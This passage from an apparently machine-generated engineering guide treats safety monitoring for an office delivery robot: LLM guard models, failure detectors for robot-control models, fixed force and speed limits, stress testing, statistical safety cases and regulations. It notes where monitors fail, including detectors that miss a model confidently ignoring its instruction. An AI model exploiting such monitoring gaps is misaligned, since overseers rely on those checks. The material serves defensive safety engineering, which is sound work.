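If the delivery robot received 1,000 instructions, one of them harmful, the guard would flag about 84 harmless instructions and have an 89% chance of catching the harmful one. Refusing every flagged instruction would annoy the staff, so the robot should ask the dispatcher to confirm each one. The guard's 2.5 s delay is acceptable while the robot stands still, but at full speed the robot would roll 3.75 m in that time.

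Llama Guard's categories also fit robots poorly, since they include defamation and elections but not parking in front of a fire door. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a later guard with 4 billion parameters that accepts custom rules and can judge images. Its F1 score was 0.81 on requests with images, compared with 0.68 for the best rival, and 0.85 on text requests, compared with 0.89 for a specialized text guard. Even at 4 bits, its weights would take about 2 GB.

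*LiteLMGuard* (2025) is much faster, at 100–160 ms on three phones, but it checks only the request. It would miss a dangerous command that the language model produces from a harmless request.

The guard in *MobileGrail* (2026) is closer to what a robot needs, because it checks the actions of a program that operates a phone. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, a version with 2 billion parameters took 4.70 s per check and used 3.67 GiB of memory. A smaller version took 5.64 s and used 1.10 GiB. Quantization lowered the main detection score by at most 1.4 points. Training the guard to write shorter explanations made it 19% faster on average but increased false alarms to 14.3% of harmless cases. The guard is fast enough to check an action that can wait, but too slow to use during a movement.

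### A memory budget for 8 GB

The robot's GPU module has only 1.5 GB of memory free, so the language model needs a second board. Suppose this board also has 8 GB, and the engineers want to keep 1 GB free for short peaks in memory use.

The working memory depends on the model's design. For each token, a model with 32 layers might store two sets of 1,024 numbers per layer, at two bytes each:

2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.13 MB

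A conversation of 8,000 tokens then takes up about 1 GB.

| Use | Memory |
|---|---|
| Operating system and drivers | 1.5 GB |
| Speech recognition | 0.7 GB |
| Main model, 4 billion weights at 8 bits | 4.0 GB |
| Working memory for 8,000 tokens | 1.0 GB |
| Buffers for calculations | 0.5 GB |
| Guard model with its own working memory | 0.8 GB |
| Total | 8.5 GB |

The total exceeds the 7 GB limit by 1.5 GB. The engineers can consider these changes:

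| Change | New total | What the robot may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the main model to about 4.5 bits per weight | 6.8 GB | Refusals and correct commands |
| Use a model with 2 billion weights at 8 bits | 6.5 GB | Understanding of complicated instructions |
| Halve the working memory | 8.0 GB | The start of long conversations |
| Remove the guard | 7.7 GB | The separate check |

Removing the guard and halving the working memory would still leave the total at 7.2 GB, so the main model has to shrink. Shrinking it may weaken its refusals and make the guard more important, but the larger guard from *MobileGrail* still would not fit. The engineers should compare the 4.5-bit model with the smaller 8-bit model on the robot's own instructions and count both missed and false refusals.

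A model's file size is a poor predictor of how much memory the model needs to run. *Less Is More* (2026) lists a 2.6 GB language model for phones with at least 8 GB of memory. In *EdgeVLN*, Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter navigation model on a Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB. One 4-bit version had 7.94 GB of weights and used 11.35 GB in total. Another had slightly smaller weights but used 15.85 GB because it ran on different software.

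Robot-control models can fit on an 8 GB board if engineers compress them heavily. *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a Jetson Orin Nano of BitVLA, a model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. It completed all 200 simulated tasks. The model file was 1.34 GiB, but the system's memory use rose by 4.4 GiB to a peak of about 6.4 GiB, partly because of other programs. That would leave little memory for a guard.

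Compression doesn't always save energy. In *LoopQ* (2026), standard 4-bit conversions cut π0.5's memory use on a Jetson Thor from 7.2 to about 3.4 GiB, but raised the GPU's energy per call from 7.0 J to between 8.0 and 8.8 J. After powering its image monitor, the delivery robot has only 4 Wh left per shift, enough to run the second board at 7 W for 34 minutes, so that board has to sleep between instructions.

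### Detecting failures in robot-control models

A VLA usually plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again. Failure detectors check the plans or the model's internal features for warning signs.

*SAFE* (2025) feeds the features from the last layer into a small network that outputs a failure score. The network learns from recorded successes and failures, and conformal calibration on successful runs sets the threshold. On simulated tasks absent from the detector's training data, the better version averaged an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. It added less than 1 ms to each run of the VLA.

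Collecting failures can be dangerous, so Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, used only successful runs. Their monitor uses a weighted sum of the features to estimate how much of the task remains. If a handover normally takes 20 s, half of it should remain after 10 s, so an estimate of 80% remaining would mean the arm is well behind. The AUROC was 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on a real robot. However, an arm waiting for a person to free a hand also falls behind, so it could trigger a false alarm.

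Another approach is to check for erratic plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes STAC, which has the model generate many possible plans at each step and compares them with the previous step's plans over the period both cover. This takes a lot of computation. In *SAFE*'s tests on a desktop GPU, generating ten plans instead of one took 1.5 times as long for one model and 2.2 times as long for another. At the lower figure, π0.5 would need about 620 ms per call on the Jetson Thor instead of 405. STAC's AUROC on unseen tasks ranged from 0.85 for one model to 0.48 for another, which is no better than guessing.

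*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares each plan only with the one before it. Its first score is the average gap between the two plans divided by the range of the planned movement. A 2 cm gap scores 0.1 if the hand moves through 20 cm, but 0.5 if it moves only 4 cm, where precision matters more. The second score is the Mahalanobis distance of the features from the training data. Either score can trigger an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead raises an alarm only when the images are unfamiliar and the plans differ widely. It detected 91% of failures this way, with far fewer false alarms than when either signal alone could trigger one.

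The added times in the table come from very different computers.

| Method | Hardware | Added time per call |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Desktop GPU (RTX 3090) | Under 1 ms |
| *VLA-FAIL* | Desktop GPU (RTX 5090) | 1–3 ms |
| *Foresight* (2026), which uses a second network with 1.3 billion parameters | Server GPU (H200) | 183 ms |
| Stop check in *EdgeVLN* | Jetson Orin NX | 13 ms per navigation step |

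Only the stop check ran on an edge device. It uses the navigation model's features to judge whether the robot has reached its goal, and adds little time to a step that already takes 0.67 s. During the timing test, the robot stood still while the device processed recorded images. In simulation, the check raised the success rate from 57.3% to 58.0%, or 13 more successes in 1,839 runs. Jonna and colleagues chose the check's thresholds on those same runs and call the gain an upper bound.

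A monitor with low overhead can still warn too late. *OGAM*'s monitor, which tracks the VLA's attention over the image, detected 87–100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3–5% of successful runs. But the median stop came 5 to 12 s into the run, partly because the warning signal had to last for 3 s. Seligmann and colleagues smooth their plan score, giving each new value a weight of only 10%. After a sudden change, the score takes seven planning steps to adjust halfway, or 3.5 s if the arm plans twice a second. That may be soon enough to prevent a dropped parcel, but not to protect a hand that reaches into the arm's path.

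These methods also detect failed tasks rather than harm. The arm can hand over a parcel successfully and still bruise someone's fingers. It can also fail without any sign of trouble. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a model that confidently ignores its instruction, and that it is not enough on its own for robots near people.

### Learned guards and fixed limits

A fixed limit restricts the robot whatever the model outputs. For example, the microcontroller could cap the arm's grip at 30 N and its hand speed at 0.25 m/s, and keep the hand inside a box above the parcel tray. The microcontroller needs only force and joint sensors to enforce these limits, and can check every command within a millisecond.

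A hard stop at the edge of a permitted area can make the arm jerk or get stuck. Control barrier functions, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as fast and minimally invasive, slow the movement gradually instead. To keep the hand at least 0.3 m from a person's face, the limit on its speed toward the face could be:

v ≤ k (d − 0.3)

Here d is the distance in meters and k sets how early the arm slows down. With k = 1 per second, the hand may approach at 0.2 m/s from 0.5 m away, but only at 0.05 m/s from 0.35 m. Unlike the limits on force and hand speed, this limit depends on measuring the face's position correctly.

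Engineers have also tried to build safety filters that learn limits for harms that are hard to express geometrically. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), one such filter stopped a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. The paper attributes this kind of problem to filters that switch abruptly between the normal controller and a safe one, and proposes smoother corrections.

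Many designs combine learned guards with fixed limits because each covers harms the other cannot. A force limit still applies to the 11% of harmful instructions that the guard might miss, but it cannot be used to decide whether room 12 should get the scissors. The robot's guard can check each instruction before the arm moves, when a few seconds' delay does no harm, and the microcontroller can check every movement. A failure detector can slow the arm between those two checks.

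The language model's output needs fixed limits too. The driving program should accept only a few commands, such as "go to", "wait" and "call the dispatcher", and only room numbers on its map. If the guard does not respond within five seconds, the robot should reject the instruction. Handing over scissors breaks none of these limits, so the robot should ask the dispatcher before it carries anything sharp, even if the guard does not flag the instruction.

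## Testing the whole system and judging the safety case

The delivery robot can fail even if every part passes its own tests. For example, the image monitor may delay the detector, or a hot chip may slow both. The final tests therefore use the robot as it will ship, with the same board, compiled model, monitors and battery.

### The test sequence

| Test | What the engineers do | What should happen |
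|---|---|---|
| Normal load | Drive for a full eight-hour shift | The robot stays within every limit |
| Worst credible load | Drive through a crowded lobby while the robot uploads a map and the radio keeps reconnecting | The robot stays within every limit |
| Heat | Drive in the warmest corridor with the vents half covered until the chip's temperature levels off | The robot stays within its limits, or slows before the detector takes more than 125 ms |
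| Low battery | Start on a ramp with an aged battery at 15% and at 5% charge | After any reset, the brake stays closed until ten new results arrive |
| Sensor loss | Freeze, unplug and smear the camera at full speed | Braking starts within 350 ms of a freeze; a smear makes the robot slow down |
| Injected faults | Flip bits in the weights, stop programs, delay messages | The robot repairs the fault, slows or stops in time |
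| Unfamiliar inputs | Place dummies on the floor, on a mobility scooter and behind a glass door | The robot stops in time, with or without an alarm |
| Monitor failure | Stop the image monitor, then hang the microcontroller's program | The robot slows to 0.5 m/s in the first case and stops in the second |

The engineers test the robot under normal load first, because the later results mean little if it already misses its limits there. After testing each stress alone, they combine stresses. The seven stresses form 21 pairs, and the engineers use the hazard analysis to help pick the most important ones, such as heat with heavy load.

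The last test, which is easy to forget, is to crash the image monitor deliberately. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, and neither does a working one that finds nothing wrong, so only this test shows whether the microcontroller reacts to a crash.

### Generating fault scenarios

Engineers tend to test for faults they have already thought of. In *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) had a language model write about 10,000 descriptions of camera problems, such as rain on the lens or glare. A diffusion model, which generates images from text, then altered real pictures to match the descriptions. This turned 796 pictures taken by a small robot into a data set of more than 350,000. A third model discarded images that did not fit their descriptions.

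They tested a lane-following network in 460 of these scenarios. In the worst fog, only 31% of its predictions fell within the tighter of two error limits, and its typical error was 99% higher than on clean images. That fog scenario was labelled "slight", so the labels do not reliably indicate severity.

The 99% is probably too high. In the same scenario, R², the share of variation in lane position that the predictions explain, fell from about 0.85 to 0.755, but it would have fallen to about 0.4 if the errors had doubled on comparable images. The diffusion model may also have moved or erased the lane while the recorded correct position stayed the same. The filter would not catch this because it checks whether an image looks foggy, not whether the lane is in the right place.

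The generating models are too large for the robot's computer, so they run on a larger machine beforehand. A companion study, *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026), generated 7,950 scenarios in a similar way and tested compiled detectors on a Jetson. The delivery robot's engineers could use such images to search for weaknesses, then physically recreate the worst cases with a smeared lens or a lamp.

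Language models can also write the test programs. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) turns written safety requirements for cars into tests that specify a fault's type, location and time. *FaultGene* (2026) runs generated faults, including dropped camera images, on embedded hardware connected to a simulated car. There, only 68% of the tests for one driving system compiled when a language model wrote them in a single attempt. Engineers should count tests that fail to compile separately, because a test that never ran can look like one that found no problem.

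### Conditions for passing

Swami's study of a classifier under load proposes that a medical device should pass only if its outputs stay stable and its P99 latency stays within the limit. The delivery robot also needs an energy limit, so its engineers might require all of the following in the same test run:

lost people = 0, P99 ≤ 100 ms, longest reaction ≤ 700 ms, average power ≤ 12 W

"Lost people" are people the detector finds in 5,000 stored images when the robot is idle but misses under stress. The P99 applies to the detector's running time. By itself, it would allow all the late images in a shift to come in one stretch of almost five minutes, but the limit on the longest reaction rules that out for the runs tested. At 12 W, measured at the battery, the robot uses 96 of its 100 Wh in eight hours.

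The system has to meet all the limits at the same time, because a change that helps with one can often make another harder to meet. For example, lowering the clock speed saves power but delays the detector. The robot is supposed to leave normal operation when it loses a sensor or when engineers inject a fault, so they judge those tests by whether it slows or stops in time.

Testers should set the pass thresholds before testing and should not repeat a failed test until the robot passes. A robot with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A new attempt should count only after the testers have found and fixed the cause of the failure.

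### A better detector can make a worse robot

Suppose a new detector misses 1% of people instead of 2% but takes 150 ms per image instead of 100. The slower processing raises the total in the reaction-time budget from 0.6 to 0.8 s, so at 1.5 m/s the robot needs 1.95 m to stop instead of 1.65 m.

The engineers compare the detectors in 10,000 deliberately difficult simulated encounters. A person steps out less than 1.65 m ahead in 100 of them, and between 1.65 and 1.95 m ahead in another 300.

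| | Old detector, 1.5 m/s | New detector, 1.5 m/s | New detector, 1.33 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions after a missed person | 198 | 96 | 99 |
| Collisions because the robot stops too late | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Total | 298 | 496 | 199 |

The more accurate detector causes two thirds more collisions at the same speed. If the robot drives 11% more slowly with this detector, it again stops within 1.65 m and has the fewest collisions. Engineers should therefore compare detectors at the speed each one allows.

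### Judging a monitor by its effect

A monitor can also catch many errors and still do little for safety. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost.

The most direct way to measure a monitor's safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost is to run the same scenarios with and without it, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. Suppose the delivery robot has 20 collisions in 2,000 simulated encounters without its image monitor. The monitor prevents 14 of these but causes two new ones by delaying the detector. The safety gain is 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%, and the residual hazard is 8 in 2,000, or 0.4%. If the monitor also reduces deliveries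 from 60 to 57 parcels per shift, the availability cost is 5%.

Guerin and colleagues showed how much a monitor's measured performance depends on the method of counting. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera image. The monitor stopped the car when the image contrast was too low or detections appeared implausibly. When the researchers counted by image, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and reduced availability by 6.5%. When they counted by accident, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%.

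Only about eight of the 53 simulations had an accident, so "half" means roughly four accidents. The 80% is high partly because each run ended at the first emergency stop. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so a real car would probably have avoided fewer accidents.

In another of their tests, a monitor rejected unsafe landing zones for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when measured zone by zone, but only about a third when measured by where the drone finally landed. Sometimes it rejected a good zone and left the drone no better option than parachuting down on the spot, so the monitor could even reduce safety. The delivery robot has the same problem if a false alarm stops it on an escape route.

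In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply the three measures to a detector that finds runways for landing aircraft. They compare monitors of the aircraft's position and angle, the image's general appearance, and the detector's internal features. But they count every image with a detection error as dangerous and treat images as independent, so their scores don't measure whether a warning comes in time. They also checked the 12,212 training images and found that only 64% met the position and angle limits for which the detector was intended. The delivery robot's engineers can check their training images in the same way, against the corridors and lighting in which the robot is intended to work.

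### What 3,000 trials can show

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to 0.16%, and the engineers would then need about 4,750 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%.

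The trials also have to be independent. If 30 volunteers each walk in front of the robot 100 times, and the result depends mainly on their size and clothing, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent trials, so the bound is about 9.5%.

This kind of test would take too long to confirm that a hazard is rare. To show at 95% confidence that collisions occur less than once in 100,000 hours, the robots would have to drive 300,000 hours without one. Ten robots working eight hours every day would need more than ten years, and the software would change many times during that period.

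The engineers can instead add an ultrasonic distance sensor to the microcontroller and test the two systems separately. Suppose the camera system misses nobody in 3,000 trials, and the ultrasonic check misses nobody in another 3,000 with the detector switched off. Each system then has a miss rate of at most about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If six people an hour step into the robot's path and the two systems fail independently, the collision rate is at most about one in 167,000 hours. This result has at least 90% confidence, because it requires both bounds to hold.

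But switching the detector off does not reproduce a real miss. A thick, dark coat may make a person hard to detect on camera and may also absorb the ultrasound. If the ultrasonic check fails in 5% of cases when the detector misses someone, the estimate becomes one collision in about 3,300 hours. To rule this out by testing alone, the engineers would need 3,000 real misses. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, that would take three million encounters.

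They therefore need another kind of evidence. For example, they can measure how strongly the thickest coats reflect ultrasound and show that the echo stays well above the sensor's threshold at the distance where the robot has to brake. They can learn more from a measured margin than from thousands of pass-or-fail trials, though someone still has to choose the right coats to measure.

### A short safety case for the robot

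A safety case has to state its claim precisely. Here, the claim could be that the robot hits someone less than once per 100,000 operating hours in this office building, excluding cases where it had no room to avoid the person. The argument is that the robot brakes in time for people it detects, the ultrasonic check stops it for nearly everyone else, and faults make it slow down or stop.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
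|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes in time for people it detects | Braking tests; reaction times under load and heat | Dry floors and a well-maintained brake |
| The camera system misses at most one person in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters without a miss | The people and lighting in the test resemble those in the building |
| The ultrasonic check catches all but one in 1,000 of the rest | 3,000 trials with the detector off; echo measurements | The two sensors do not miss the same people |
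| Faults lead to a slowdown or stop | Frozen camera, power cuts, flipped bits, stopped monitors | The list of faults includes the important ones |

An assessor can look for the assumption that most affects the collision rate by changing one assumption at a time. Doubling the number of people who step into the robot's path doubles the rate, but if the ultrasonic check misses 5% instead of 0.1% of the people the detector misses, the rate rises 50-fold. The assessor should therefore challenge the assumption that the two sensors fail independently, and ask which coats the engineers tested, who chose them and what happened in the worst case.

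The claim does not cover people who step out too close for the robot to stop. A separate part of the case has to cover them, for instance by requiring the robot to slow to 0.5 m/s near doors, since at that speed it needs only 0.38 m to stop. Blocked escape routes and accidents during loading also need their own arguments.

### What standards and laws require

No single standard defines when this evidence is enough. The broadest guide is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that supervise AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It discusses most of the methods a robot like this needs, including those for system testing, supervision, and dealing with hardware faults and drift. However, the certification company Nemko explains that the report is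 guidance and sets no mandatory requirements.

A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. Part 2 will give guidance, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples.

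| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in all industries | Published in January 2024 | Which methods and limits to choose |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same, with requirements | In development; voting on a draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 | The final requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 | How to meet its requirements in daily work |
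| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle hazards that occur without a fault | Published in 2022 | Data quality and the rest of the AI life cycle |
| US FDA guidance | AI in medical devices | Draft from January 2025 | The final text and specific timing tests |

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety plan, measurable safety requirements, control of the training data, testing and a safety argument. It applies only to road vehicles, but the robot's engineers could use it as a checklist. In March 2026, ISO dropped a proposal for a second part, according to the project entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*.

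For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 18 professionals to find out how car makers apply ISO/PAS 8800. Some interviewees knew the document, but the researchers found no formal use of it. The interviewees described hazard analyses written after the code, too many product variants to test, and shortcuts in complying with older standards. One thought it made no sense to have a safety case for each of thousands of software updates.

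Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend reducing the number of variants and setting fixed points during development at which teams check their compliance. Most of the interviewees for their thesis had no practical experience with ISO/PAS 8800, and more than half worked in Sweden. The thesis is therefore better evidence that companies have been slow to adopt ISO/PAS 8800 than that it fails when they use it.

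The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The guidance covers the whole life of a device and the documents a maker should submit. According to Swami, it requires makers to assess robustness under foreseeable conditions of use. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing the guidance is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, up from second-tier priority the year before. In August 2026, the agency also published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, asking for comments on topics including risk assessment and monitoring after release (FDA, 2026).

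The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on January 20, 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that wording covers a detector that stops learning before its release. The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs such an outside assessment. The act was originally due to apply to these products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028. The robot's maker has to check the amended text for the date and for how the act applies to machinery.

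### After release

Some problems appear only once a system is in use. Swami cites a study of 950 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the FDA, 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

To investigate a failure, engineers need records from before it happened. For each image, the delivery robot could store 32 bytes with the time, the nearest person, the detector's confidence and running time, the unfamiliarity score, the speed, the chip temperature and any flags. These records would take 9.2 MB per shift, so 100 shifts would fit in less than 1 GB. Storing every image at 100 KB each would take 29 GB per shift, so the robot can instead keep the latest images in memory and save only those from 5 s before to 5 s after each alarm, about 10 MB per alarm. The microcontroller can keep its own records of the last 10 s in 3.2 KB of memory that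 survives a reset.

The robot should also save some images at random, for example one every ten minutes, because no alarm goes off when every safeguard misses a person. The engineers should blur the faces and delete the images after review. Each record also needs the model, compiler and firmware versions so that engineers can link a failure to an update.

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or in the detector's performance. Engineers can look for it by comparing each shift's flag rate, confidence and unfamiliarity scores with those from the first few weeks. They should compare whole shifts rather than individual images, because with so many closely related images even a trivial difference looks statistically significant. They can also count how often the microcontroller has to brake because the driving program didn't. If that number rises from two to ten per shift, the detector may be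 missing more people, or someone may have put a new cabinet in the corridor. Engineers can find out which by looking at the saved images.

An update can invalidate old test results even if it improves the model. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification because the system's behavior gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
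| Retrained or reconverted model | Disagreements with the old version, hard cases such as dark coats, monitor thresholds, timing, memory and power |
| Compiler, driver or inference library | Output comparison, timing under load and heat, peak memory |
| Microcontroller firmware | Every braking test, frozen camera, power cuts, watchdog |
| Monitor or alarm rule | False alarms on ordinary drives, reaction time, scenarios with and without the monitor |
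| Camera or lens | Detection distance, monitor calibration, sensor loss |

A medical device maker can submit a plan for future changes and have the FDA review it with the original device. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) reports that the agency issued its final guidance on such plans in August 2025. The delivery robot's engineers could write a similar plan that lists the permitted changes, the tests for each and the results that would block a release.

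They should install each update on one robot first and keep the old version ready. If that robot runs for a 40-hour week without serious problems, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that such problems occur less than about once every 13 hours, so this trial can't replace the tests in the table.
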